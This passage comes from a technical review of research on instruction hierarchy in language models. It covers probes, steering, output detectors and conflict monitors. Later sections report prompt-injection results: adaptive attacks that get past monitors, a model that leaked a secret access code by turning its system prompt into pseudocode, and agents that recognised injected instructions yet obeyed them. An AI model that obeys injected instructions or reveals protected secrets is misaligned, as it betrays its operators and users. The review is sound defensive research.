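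Zhu and colleagues partly closed this gap in their medical models by training two probes at each layer. One separates inputs with a misleading sentence from clean inputs. The other, trained only on the conflicting inputs, predicts whether the answer will follow the sentence or the image. The first probe may detect only that an extra sentence is there, but researchers can still use the two probes to check whether the sentence's presence and the outcome are readable at the same layers.

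### Predicting obedience when nothing conflicts

Even before work on conflicts, predictions from activations were accurate for familiar kinds of instruction and failed for new ones. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations predict that a model will fail to follow a single instruction that nothing contradicts. They used five types of instruction, such as including certain keywords or ending with a set sentence, and paired each with the same 100 tasks. Four small open models, including two from the Llama 2 family, followed the instructions 57% to 71% of the time.

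The team trained linear probes to predict success from the activations at three points. They tested the probes on held-out tasks, and then on a held-out type of instruction. The ranges below are AUROCs across the four models at an early-to-middle layer.

| Token | New tasks | New instruction types |
|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.74–0.88 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Middle of the response | 0.54–0.58 | 0.48–0.58 |
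| Last of the response | 0.72–0.86 | 0.50–0.53 |

Expanding the data to 25 instruction types with 20 tasks each did not improve transfer to new types. Heo and colleagues conclude that no single dimension represents instruction-following across all types, but that a model's activations may indicate whether it will comply before it starts writing.

The second conclusion needs a metadata baseline, as the conflict probes do. Phi-3-mini complied every time with one of the five types of instruction. Since it succeeded on 71% of prompts overall, a classifier given only the type of instruction would reach an AUROC of at least 0.64 by ranking that type above the others, and more if success rates differed among the other four. The probe's 0.88 on Phi-3-mini is well above that, but the margin is smaller than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

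Heo and colleagues also tested what their probe direction represents. They took 20 prompts that forbade certain keywords and made three versions of each: one reworded, one with an easier instruction, and one with a more familiar task. In both Llama 2 models, rewording shifted the activations along the probe's direction more consistently than the other two changes did. The direction may therefore have more to do with phrasing than with the difficulty of the request.

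Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested prediction on prompts that vary in this way. They rewrote each prompt from a standard benchmark nine times, by rephrasing it, adding a compatible requirement, or altering a detail such as the word limit. A logistic-regression probe on the last prompt token predicted success with an AUROC of 0.757 on Qwen3-8B and 0.759 on Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.549 and 0.518, barely better than chance. The probability the model assigned to the prompt's wording was no more useful. The activations therefore carry information about success that is missing from the models' stated confidence, though Dong and colleagues still judge the probes far from reliable.

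Some of what a probe detects at the end of the prompt may have little to do with a plan. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026, *How LLMs Follow Instructions*) probed three models on nine tasks and found that probes transferred weakly between tasks, though they transferred better between tasks that need similar skills. They conclude that models monitor whether they are satisfying a constraint as they generate text, rather than planning how to satisfy it beforehand. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Heo's results, where the middle of the response was the least informative point. However, probing an arbitrary word halfway through a response is a crude way to look for monitoring, since the activations there are mostly about the next word.

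These studies suggest that Balp-Straffon's outcome probes may be predicting whether a particular demand gets met, which does not require representing who issued it or any opposing demand. However, Heo's models often failed at unopposed instructions, while Balp-Straffon's models met unopposed demands at least 94% of the time, so when the system prompt's demand fails in the conflict prompts, the user's demand is nearly always the cause. A probe at the end of the prompt could still succeed by detecting only which format the reply is about to take and where that format was requested.

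### Reading the finished response

If predicting a violation is difficult, a developer could check for one after the model has answered. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELCD, a detector that reads the activations of the completed response before the user sees it. ELCD flags "response drift", which occurs when the user's instruction conflicts with the system prompt and the response breaks the system prompt's constraint.

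ELCD takes two vectors from the model's last layer, the activations at the final token and the average over all the tokens in the response, and joins them into one vector $v$. A small neural network $f_\phi$ turns $v$ into two numbers, and the energy is

$$E(v) = -\log\left(e^{f_1} + e^{f_2}\right).$$

If the network outputs 3 and 1, the energy is about $-3.1$. If it outputs 0.5 and 0, the energy is about $-1.0$. Ma and colleagues trained the network on pairs of one compliant response and one drifting response. The loss for each pair is

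$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + E(v_{\text{compliant}}) - E(v_{\text{drifting}})\big),$$

so the network pays a penalty until the drifting response's energy is at least 1 higher. After training, compliant responses mostly fell between $-6$ and $-3$ and drifting ones between $-2$ and $+2$, with a boundary near $-2.5$. At that boundary the detector would pass the response with energy $-3.1$ and flag the one with $-1.0$.

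The energy is the score of a separate classifier trained on labelled examples. Despite its name, it doesn't measure tension inside the language model, and training the classifier with another loss function would give the same kind of detector.

The training data covers eight kinds of constraint: language, digits, JSON, lists, quotation marks, sentence count, word count and capitalisation. Each comes in both directions, with 100 conflicting prompts and 100 normal ones per direction, for a total of 3,200 prompts. A program labelled each response by whether it obeyed the system prompt, and people audited a sample of the labels. For a harder test, Ma and colleagues used three IHEval tasks that were not in ELCD's training data: language detection, translation and verb extraction.

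They report the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of drifting responses:

| Model | Familiar kinds of conflict | Unseen kinds of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.67% | 16.59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.27% | 10.27% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.45% | 12.89% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.70% | 18.10% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.11% | 45.00% |

With its threshold set to catch 95% of the violations in the test set, ELCD would wrongly flag about 27 of every 1,000 compliant responses from Mistral-7B on familiar conflicts and 166 on unseen ones. The best competing detector would flag 905 and 741. The comparison favors ELCD because it trained on these labels, while the five competitors, which were prompt-injection detectors and similar general methods, did not. A developer would also have to set the threshold in advance rather than fit it to the test set. The results are also sensitive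 to the gap used in the loss. On Llama-2-7B, the false-positive rate rose from 15.70% with a gap of 1 to 20.37% with a gap of 1.2 and 21.87% with a gap of 0.5.

The data also confounds the presence of a conflict with its outcome. By definition, a response can drift only if there is a conflict, and in the normal prompts the user's message contains no instruction of its own. Every drifting response therefore comes from a prompt with an opposing instruction, and many of the compliant ones come from prompts without one. The activations over the response depend on everything before it, so ELCD could do fairly well by detecting that the user had asked for something different. One of the eight kinds of conflict also isn't strict, because a response of exactly ten sentences satisfies a request for at least five.

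Even if ELCD had learned to detect only violations, it would still be detecting them after they occurred. When a system prompt requires English and the response is in French, the average activation over the response almost certainly encodes French, because the model needs to represent the language of the text to continue it. Since the training data includes the reverse case, French alone doesn't indicate a violation, and the detector has to compare the language of the response with what the system prompt requires. A proofreader could make the same comparison without knowing why the author chose French or whether the author had noticed the rule.

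For systems that don't expose activations during generation, Ma and colleagues propose running ELCD by passing the finished conversation through the model again and reading the activations from that second pass. Those activations would be the same if another model or a person had written the response, so ELCD can't detect any trace of a decision that the text doesn't already reveal. This hardly matters to an operator who wants to stop bad responses, but a probe at the last token of the prompt is far more informative about whether a model represents which side will win.

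Comparison with a classifier that uses only the visible text would show how much the activations add. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for predicting whether a model's answer to a question would be right. The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared. It beat a set of simple surface features by 0.243 in AUROC and a classifier based on word frequencies by 0.118, but another predictor that used only the visible text did about as well as the probe. For ELCD, the equivalent would be a text classifier trained on the same labels and given the system prompt and the response. On the familiar conflicts, the text alone is enough to identify every violation, since the program that produced the labels used nothing else.

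## Whether changing the signal changes the decision

A probe can predict which instruction a model will follow from activations that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Both are $+1$ when the response will follow the system prompt and $-1$ when it will follow the user, but later layers use only $x$. A probe on $y$ is right every time, but changing $y$ doesn't affect the response. A real model might have a signal like $y$ if it represented how insistent the user sounds, and it followed insistent users more often for some unrelated reason.

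Researchers test for this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations during generation to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 that points toward "the response follows the system prompt". Additive steering changes the activations $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and projection steering changes them to

$$h' = h + (T - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

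Additive steering moves every prompt's activation the same distance $\alpha$ along $v$. Projection steering instead sets the activation's projection onto $v$ to a target $T$, so $v \cdot h' = T$ for every prompt. If two prompts have projections of $-3$ and $-1$, additive steering with $\alpha = 4$ moves them to $1$ and $3$, while projection steering with $T = 2$ moves both to $2$.

### Steering Llama toward the system prompt

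Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, which nearly always sides with the user. They used four of their 41 conflicts: JSON against plain text, bulleted against numbered lists, past against present tense, and opening with "Hello" against opening with "Greetings". They tested each conflict in both directions with 96 prompts per direction, so every steering setting produced 768 responses.

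At layer 12 they trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each conflict and averaged the four directions $\theta^{(c)}$, rescaling the result to length 1:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{\frac14\sum_{c=1}^{4}\theta^{(c)}}{\left\lVert \frac14\sum_{c=1}^{4}\theta^{(c)}\right\rVert}.$$

The table shows how often readable responses followed the system prompt, which the team calls genuine compliance.

| Direction added at layer 12 | Strength $\alpha$ | Genuine compliance |
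|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.132 |
| Mean of the four probes | +5 | 0.395 |
| Mean of the four probes | +6 | 0.456 |
| Mean of the four probes | +7 | 0.530 |
| Any one of the four probes | +5 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Mass-mean direction | not stated | 0.156 |

The curve flattened beyond $+7$, and by $+10$ the responses were severely repetitive. Projection steering on the matching scale reached 0.522, and its main advantage was that the text stayed coherent at extreme strengths.

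The mass-mean direction separated the two outcomes best on these four conflicts, but pushing the activations along it barely changed the responses and caused refusals and repetition. The earlier example of two correlated numbers may explain why. In that example, the activations vary least along the mass-mean direction, with a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 1 along the axis on which the outcome varies. A push of length 2 is therefore about six standard deviations along the mass-mean direction but two along the axis. A push of six standard deviations could give later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training.

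### One shared direction or four separate ones

The success of the mean could reflect either a "system wins" direction that the four conflicts share and averaging brings out, or four unrelated directions. The team scored every setting on all eight cells, and a probe that steered only its own conflict could affect only two of them. Even if it raised both to 1 and left the rest at 0.132, it would score 0.35. The mean of four perpendicular directions has a component of one half along each, so a push of $+7$ would deliver $+3.5$ to every conflict.

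The team could separate these explanations by building the mean from three conflicts and using it to steer the fourth. Measuring the angles between the four probes would also help. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links reliable steering to how closely the individual differences averaged into a vector agree in direction. Since the team found little sign of a general outcome direction in transfer tests on two other models, four separate pushes are at least as plausible as a shared one.

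### Responses that fool the checker

Steering can break a model's text in ways that happen to satisfy a checker. In one setting, Balp-Straffon's team measured a raw compliance rate of 0.276 while 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops. A model stuck on a single present-tense sentence, for instance, uses no past-tense verbs. The team therefore used fixed rules to label the quality of every response, and computed

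$$\text{genuine compliance} = \frac{\text{genuine responses that follow the system prompt}}{\text{all genuine responses}}.$$

This removes the loops from the score, so 0.530 is a share of the responses that remained, not of all 768. Six of the eight cells scored above 0.65, including 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.67. Even if the other two cells scored zero, the plain average would be at least 0.59. Assuming these figures come from the same strength, the pooled score could fall to 0.530 only if the filter discarded more responses from the cells that steering had moved than from the others. By this arithmetic, it discarded at least one response in seven.

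The filter doesn't catch every distortion either. In one case, the system prompt required the present tense, while the user asked for the past tense and for ways to save money on a tight budget. Without steering, Llama gave its advice in the past tense. At $+5$, it wrote that the user "will not be able to find any practical ways to save money" and continued similarly. This didn't answer the question, but the checker still recorded that Llama had followed the system prompt, because it counts the future tense as present. In another case, steering made Llama open with "Hello", as the system prompt required, then say that it couldn't engage in conversation, and then give a shortened answer.

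### The cells that never moved

In two of the conflicts, steering's success rate stayed at or near zero at every strength the team tried. One is the case from the start of this report, where the system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain English. A diagram in the paper shows steering producing valid JSON in this kind of conflict, but that result must have been rare at best. The other is a conflict over tense, apparently the one where the system prompt asks for the past tense.

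In the reversed cells, where the system prompt demanded plain English or the present tense, compliance rose to 0.85 and 0.95. A vector that only discouraged JSON and past-tense verbs would produce this pattern in all four cells, regardless of which role made the demand. It would also benefit from the checker's leniency towards the future tense.

That explanation fails for the other two conflicts. Steering raised compliance for both kinds of list and both greetings, whichever was in the system prompt, and a push towards one particular format could not do that. So the vector carries something tied to the system prompt, at least for those conflicts. Balp-Straffon's team tested only one model and compared four kinds of direction without including a random one, although the weak results from the mass-mean direction show that not every direction works.

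### Borrowing authority from a majority

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng tried to give the system prompt the authority that a majority has over Llama-3.1-8B. Zeng averaged the layer-12 MLP outputs over prompts where a majority and a minority made conflicting demands, and subtracted the average over prompts where the system and user did:

$$v = \mu_{\text{majority}} - \mu_{\text{system–user}}.$$

Adding this to a system–user prompt should make Llama treat the system prompt more like a majority. Zeng examined a few examples and did not measure success rates.

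In one of Zeng's examples, the user asked for the capital of China in at least thirty words, while the system prompt required fewer than five. Stronger steering gave shorter replies, but none of the five that Zeng lists met the system prompt's limit. At strength 7 the reply had 29 words, which met neither requirement. At strength 10 it was "I is a fascinating city known at the West." When Zeng swapped the requirements, so that the system prompt required the longer reply, stronger steering again shortened the replies.

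The second example concerned how often to use the word "like" while explaining linear regression. When the system prompt required at least ten uses and the user asked for fewer than two, the count rose from 4 at strength 2 to 20 at strength 8. When these requirements were swapped, the model used the word 339 times at strength 8, repeating "I's like a genius" over and over.

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following without regard to role. The evidence that the effect doesn't depend on role is better than the evidence that the vector strengthens instruction-following. It pushed toward shorter replies and more uses of "like" regardless of who had asked for them, but several replies satisfied neither demand, and a filter like Balp-Straffon's would have removed the loop of 339.

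A random vector of the same length also shortened replies at high strengths in the first word-count prompt, and left replies to the swapped version at a single word. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a steering experiment on the model OLMo in which one random direction moved the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths, but the probe-guided directions moved it 18 to 34 points relative to that random one. Comparing a vector with many random directions would show whether its effect lies outside their usual range.

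Zeng's vector may have failed because the two sets of prompts it contrasts differ in layout as well as in authority, as in Zeng's comparison of probes, and because neither set is limited to prompts where the model obeyed the higher-ranked demand. Balp-Straffon's probes instead contrast responses that followed the system prompt with responses that followed the user. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found, across several tasks and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, that the activations that make good steering vectors are better explained by what the model is about to do than by whether the target behaviour appears in the text.

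### Steering between the prompt and memory

When a prompt says that a Python function no longer exists, a model can either avoid the function or use it from memory. Bae and colleagues tried to steer Llama 3 models toward each behavior. They took the average difference between activations on prompts with and without a conflict, kept only the part along the weights of a probe that predicts whether the response follows the prompt or memory, and added or subtracted the result. The vector's direction therefore comes from predicting the outcome, but its length and sign come from the presence of a conflict, so they may not be right for changing which source the model follows.

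They counted a success only when steering changed a response that had not already gone the desired way.

| Coding benchmark | Model size | Toward memory | Toward the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalPlus | 1B | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| | 3B | 31.8% | 17.1% |
| | 8B | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| MBPPPlus | 1B | 0.0% | 23.9% |
| | 3B | 41.2% | 6.0% |
| | 8B | 20.0% | 5.7% |

A probe trained on factual questions also steered the 8B model on code, with success rates of 25.0% toward memory and 9.2% toward the prompt, or 12.6% overall. Bae and colleagues summarise their results as an improvement of up to 12.6% over a random baseline. This matches the overall success rate, but their table of steering results includes no random baseline.

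The omission matters because a response counts as following the prompt whenever it leaves out the forbidden function, and any disturbance might cause that. On code, the models also answered mostly from memory, so few of the 100 prompts in each experiment were available for steering toward memory, and the percentages for that direction are noisy. The team used only one steering strength, and a higher one might have worked better. In Llama-3.1-8B, Balp-Straffon's vector gained more than 13 points when the strength rose from $+5$ to $+7$.

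*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses a safer design for steering a model between a passage and its memory. It sorts responses by whether they contain only the memorised answer, only the passage's answer, both or neither, so broken text with neither answer can't count as a success. It also chooses the steering strength on one part of the data and reports results on another.

### Predicting a response without controlling it

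A study of cultural advice shows the clearest gap between predicting a model's decision from its activations and controlling that decision. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gave models false claims about local customs in 9,261 scenarios set in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a present at a birthday party in Indonesia, and the prompt falsely says that people there generally open gifts at once. Qwen-3.5-27B still recommended the real custom in 42.9% of its answers, and a linear probe on its activations just before the answer predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.917.

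The team then used a sparse autoencoder to look for single features behind this prediction. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few active features, each with its own fixed direction. One feature at layer 34 and beyond predicted resistance with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87. It was active in 89% of the answers that resisted the false claim and 37% of those that did not. It also tended to be active when Qwen departed from a true claim, so it tracks departure from the prompt's claim, whether true or false.

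To test whether the feature controls the answer, the team set its activation $a$ to a chosen value $t$ while Qwen wrote:

$$h' = h + (t - a)\,d,$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction. This has the same form as projection steering. On 200 scenarios, Qwen resisted in 46.2% of answers without any intervention.

| Intervention | Answers that resist | Change relative to a random feature (95% interval) |
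|---|---|---|
| Feature off | 46.2% | +0.2 points (−2.2 to 2.8) |
| Feature on | 49.5% | +3.5 points (0.0 to 7.0) |
| Feature on at three times the value | 49.5% | +4.8 points (0.8 to 9.0) |

Tripling the value widened the gap only because the random feature lowered resistance at that strength. The interventions did affect the output, since they changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers. Arif and colleagues conclude that by these layers many directions carry the response and the single feature is only a readout of it.

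Cutting off the model's access to the false claim had much larger effects. Blocking attention to the claim during answering raised resistance from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma-3-12B, about the rates these models reach when the prompt never makes the claim. In Qwen, overwriting the activations at the claim's words before layer 24 raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%. But these interventions remove one side of the conflict, much as deleting the sentence would. They show where the claim enters the answer, not how a model weighs it against what it knows.

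### When a readable direction also steers

Probe accuracy sometimes helps researchers choose where to intervene. *REAL* (2025) ranked the layers of Llama3-8B by how well a probe distinguished answers based on a passage from answers based on memory. Steering at the layers that scored above 0.88 made the model substantially better at giving the desired answer. The probe was used only to choose the layers, and the steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders.

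However, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples lay in the activations and how well the resulting vector steered the model.

Whether later computation uses the direction seems to matter more. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how accessible 24 families of concepts were to the model's final step, which converts activations into scores for the next word. That accessibility correlated with the steering effect at between 0.72 and 0.87. Adding $\alpha v$ changes a word's score by roughly $\alpha\,(r \cdot v)$, where $r$ is the direction that raises that score. If $r \cdot v$ is zero, the push doesn't change that word's score, though a probe along $v$ can still be perfect. The approximation leaves out how intermediate layers transform the change, so it fits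 pushes in late layers better than Balp-Straffon's push at layer 12.

### What a successful push establishes

Successful steering, with suitable controls, shows that a direction can influence the choice. Balp-Straffon's result is good evidence of that for Llama-3.1-8B on lists and greetings, but it doesn't show that Llama normally uses that direction to decide. The model in the earlier example, which follows the most recent request about format, shows why. Adding a strong enough "write JSON" direction would make it return JSON, as the system prompt asks, even though it would still ignore who made each request.

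Successful steering doesn't identify a single direction either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many directions at a layer have equivalent effects on behaviour, because many changes to the activations barely affect the output. Adding any of those changes to a working vector gives another working vector, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which one the model uses.

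Removing the signal is a better test of whether a model relies on it. In the unsteered responses where Llama followed the system prompt (about 13%), a researcher could use projection steering to set $v \cdot h$ midway between its averages for the two outcomes, and check whether Llama still follows the system prompt. If it does, the model had another way of reaching that choice. If it doesn't, and random directions of the same size make no difference, the direction probably plays a part in the unsteered decision. Arif's team ran this kind of test by switching off Qwen's feature, and resistance stayed at 46.2%.

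## Detecting a conflict and still following the wrong instruction

Arif's team found a feature that predicted Qwen's answers without controlling them. Similarly, a model can be very good at detecting a conflict when asked about it and still follow the wrong instruction. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B a system prompt that told it to respond only in English, and after some ordinary conversation the user asked it to rewrite its last reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one turn of conversation (a user message and a reply), but never after eight. When asked at the end of the same conversations whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, Gemma answered almost perfectly at every length.

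Every one of these conversations ended with the French request, so always answering yes would also have earned a perfect score. Gemma's answers about its own replies are better evidence. When asked whether its reply had violated a higher-ranked instruction, Gemma was again nearly perfect. After one turn, about 38% of the replies were violations, so always answering yes would have scored only about 38%.

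Both questions also make the task easier by specifying that instructions have ranks, which message to examine, and that the model should not carry out the user's request. The model only has to find the rule about English and make the comparison.

### Which step fails

Kariyappa and Suh split obedience to the hierarchy into three steps: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving any conflict between them by rank, and realising that decision in the response. When a response breaks the hierarchy, they check the reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer, for the earliest step that went wrong. If Gemma never mentions the rule about English in its trace, that is an identification failure. If it mentions both instructions but decides to follow the user's, that is a resolution failure. If it decides to answer in English but then answers in French, that is a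 realisation failure.

One study took conflicts from IHEval, inserted zero, four or eight harmless turns between the two instructions, and used a language model to label which step had failed in the traces of responses that broke the hierarchy. Violations generally rose with the number of turns, but the failing step varied by model and task. On rules about format and wording, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed mostly at resolution when there were no extra turns, and increasingly at identification as turns were added. Gemma-4-31B also shifted towards identification failures, though it failed much less often. On requests for protected information, Qwen failed mostly at resolution and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly at realisation.

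In one realisation failure, the system prompt contained a secret access code and a rule against revealing it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt. The model noted in its reasoning trace that the response must not contain the access code, then translated the whole system prompt into pseudocode, including the access code.

Kariyappa and Suh treat the traces as "diagnostic evidence rather than as an infallible record of latent computation". A model can represent an instruction without writing it down, so an identification failure means only that the trace doesn't mention the instruction. A trace can also contain the right decision while the answer depends on something else, such as the language of the latest request.

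They also diagnosed only the failures. Suppose the trace omits the system prompt's rule in 60% of the responses that break it. That omission doesn't explain the failures if it is equally common in responses that obey the rule. Labelling the traces of some obedient responses would show whether it is.

### Asking the model every time

If a model can detect a conflict when asked, a developer can ask it every time. Kariyappa and Suh built two monitors that use the same model to check for conflicts. The input monitor runs alongside the main response and checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If it does, the system discards the response, inserts a warning that names the conflict, and starts again. The output monitor checks the finished draft for violations and has the model rewrite it if necessary. On requests without a conflict, the input monitor raised the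 median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%.

On rules about format and wording, the output monitor cut violations by 81% to 99% in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. A fixed reminder of the hierarchy, placed after the offending message, also cut violations sharply, but the input monitor's specific warning cut them further. Claude had more trouble protecting secret information, partly because the output monitor often accepted refusals that quoted the secret.

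The monitors did less well against an attacker that could adapt. Kariyappa and Suh let another model revise its attack up to eight times, seeing the response each time. The input monitor cut the success rate of these attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3, and the output monitor cut it by 49% and 30%. In nearly all the attacks that still succeeded against the input monitor, the monitor had detected the conflict, so the model obeyed the attacker despite having a warning about the conflict in its context. The output monitor, by contrast, usually failed because it had classified the offending draft as compliant.

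### Conflicts that models don't mention

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) measured how often models point out a conflict without being asked. They gave five small and mid-sized models a system prompt with two opposing personas of equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller, and 20 tasks for each of eight pairs. When asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, the models said no in 72% of answers. While doing the tasks, they said the personas were incompatible in only 22% of answers, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and mentioned nothing in 42%.

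The models nearly always answered anyway. In 45% of responses they followed one persona and dropped the other, in 30% they compromised, and in 23% they gave each persona its own part of the answer. A judge model scored each response on a five-point scale between the two personas, and 35% of the compromises leaned to one side. For the buyer and seller, 62% of them leaned towards the buyer.

Neither persona outranks the other, so no response here follows the wrong instruction. Lee and colleagues interpret the gap between 72% and 22% as a failure to disclose conflicts that the models can recognise. But a model might work out that two roles are incompatible only when someone asks. Roles that are incompatible in general may also agree on a particular task, leaving no conflict to disclose. For example, a helpful adviser and a cautious one might both recommend seeing a doctor. All eight pairs were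 opposites, so the 72% also can't be compared with how often the models would call two compatible roles incompatible.

When models comment on a conflict, they don't necessarily side with the system prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured how often responses to system–user conflicts mentioned the contradiction. The table lists those rates with each model's System Authority Delta, which is positive if the model follows an instruction better in the system prompt than in the user message.

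| Model | Responses that comment on the conflict | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.3% | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.2% | +0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.3% | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% | −0.29 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.1% | +0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1.0% | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | −0.15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.3% | +0.20 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight models. Gemma-3-27B commented most and showed almost no preference for the system prompt, while Gemma-4-31B had the strongest preference and seldom commented. A comparison within a single model would be more informative. If Gemma-3-27B followed the system prompt equally often whether or not it commented, that would be good evidence that noticing the conflict made no difference to its choice. Balp-Straffon and colleagues don't report that comparison.

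### Conflicts over which task to do

Most of the conflicts above concern how to carry out a task, but *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) uses conflicts over which task to carry out. In one, the system prompt tells the model to wrap the user's message in a pair of tags, and the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. Under each instruction, the other is text to process. A program computes the correct output for each instruction, so the team could check responses exactly.

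They sorted failures into the same three steps, using the model's stated reading of the task, its stated priority and its answer. Realisation was the largest category in eight of nine models, accounting for 69.1% to 98.2% of failures. The exception was Gemma4-12B, where identification accounted for 53.9%, realisation for 39.9% and resolution for 6.2%.

The breakdown isn't strong evidence that models resolve conflicts correctly and then disobey, because it covers only responses that matched neither program's output. Many of the tasks are easy to get wrong, such as reversing every character in a message, so a model can choose the right task and make a mistake carrying it out. The breakdown also leaves out responses that carried out the user's instruction perfectly. Gemma4-12B gave the correct output on 42.3% of the 9,544 prompts, which leaves about 5,500 failures. The breakdown covers 3,272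 of them, so the other 2,200 or so must have done exactly what the user asked. The same subtraction gives only about 140 such responses for Qwen3.5-9B.

### Training on conflicts

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on these conflicts. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, in this case the response that followed the system prompt over the one that followed the user. They divided each model's performance on conflicting prompts by its performance on matching prompts without a conflict. This ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma, on average across four benchmarks with other kinds of conflict. Average performance without a conflict changed by less than two points.

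The training could work without teaching a model to detect conflicts. In every example, the right response treats the system prompt as an instruction and the user's message as data. A model could learn that rule from the roles alone, without comparing the two messages. It can't have learned to treat every user message as data, because it would then have stopped answering ordinary requests. But the gains may come from a stronger signal of where text comes from, rather than a signal that a conflict is present.

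Zheng and colleagues trained models to reason explicitly about the conflict. They took 7,192 prompts whose system messages contain rules that a program can check, and had Claude rewrite half of the user requests to conflict with those rules. They used reinforcement learning to reward responses that passed the check. The table gives scores on IHEval's conflicting prompts.

| Model | No written reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and a reminder | After reinforcement learning |
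|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

The reminder, which also includes an instruction to think about how the two messages relate, improves Qwen3.6-35B-A3B nearly as much as training does. The smaller models gain much more from training. Qwen3-8B did not improve when trained with random rewards, so the improvement depends on rewarding the right responses. Even after training, Qwen3-8B scored 89.9% on prompts without a conflict and 26 points lower on prompts with one.

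Zheng and colleagues kept the reminder in the prompt during training, and apparently during these tests too. The results therefore show that training helps a model act on a conflict when the prompt tells it to look for one, but they don't show that the model has learned to look for conflicts without the reminder.

### Exposure, recognition and success in injected instructions

Prompt injection researchers have separated detection from obedience in models' activations. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, as agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments where agents read untrusted text such as emails. Each time a model was about to respond, they labelled that point as exposed if the latest tool result contained an injected instruction,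 whether or not the model then obeyed it.

Dong and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations just before each response. They trained on 8 combinations of system prompt, environment and attack style, and tested on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best layer in each model reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. They chose the best layer using the test data, which slightly inflates the scores, but by far too little to explain the gap over random directions.

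Like the presence probes for injections described earlier, these probes may detect only a command in an odd place, which is simpler than detecting a conflict. Two of Dong's results suggest this. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which had not yet been trained as assistants. In the finished Qwen3.5-9B, the signal was strongest at layer 2 of 32, which is very early for a comparison of two instructions.

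The models often followed the injected instruction anyway. Dong's study, as cited by Gupta and Tembey, also examined 634 moments when Qwen3-8B had just read an injected instruction and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to guard against it. In another 30.9%, it didn't discuss the risk at all. On the same model, probes for exposure to an injected instruction reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 on held-out data, while probes trained to predict whether the attack would succeed reached 0.825 to 0.891.

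Some of the difference between those two probes may be unavoidable. Dong and colleagues sampled the agents' main runs with enough randomness that, given the same context, an agent could obey an injection on one run and not on another. No probe can predict that variation from activations computed before the response begins, but the variation doesn't affect whether the context contains an injection.

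Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B, using 2,000 attacks per model. PIShield is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. The J-lens converts activations into words, which can be searched for attack-related concepts. Attention Tracker measures how much certain attention heads shift their attention away from the trusted instruction. The other two are Dong's exposure probe and a role probe that measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system message. For each detector, Gupta and Tembey calculated one AUROC for telling successful attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts and another for telling failed attacks from the same prompts.

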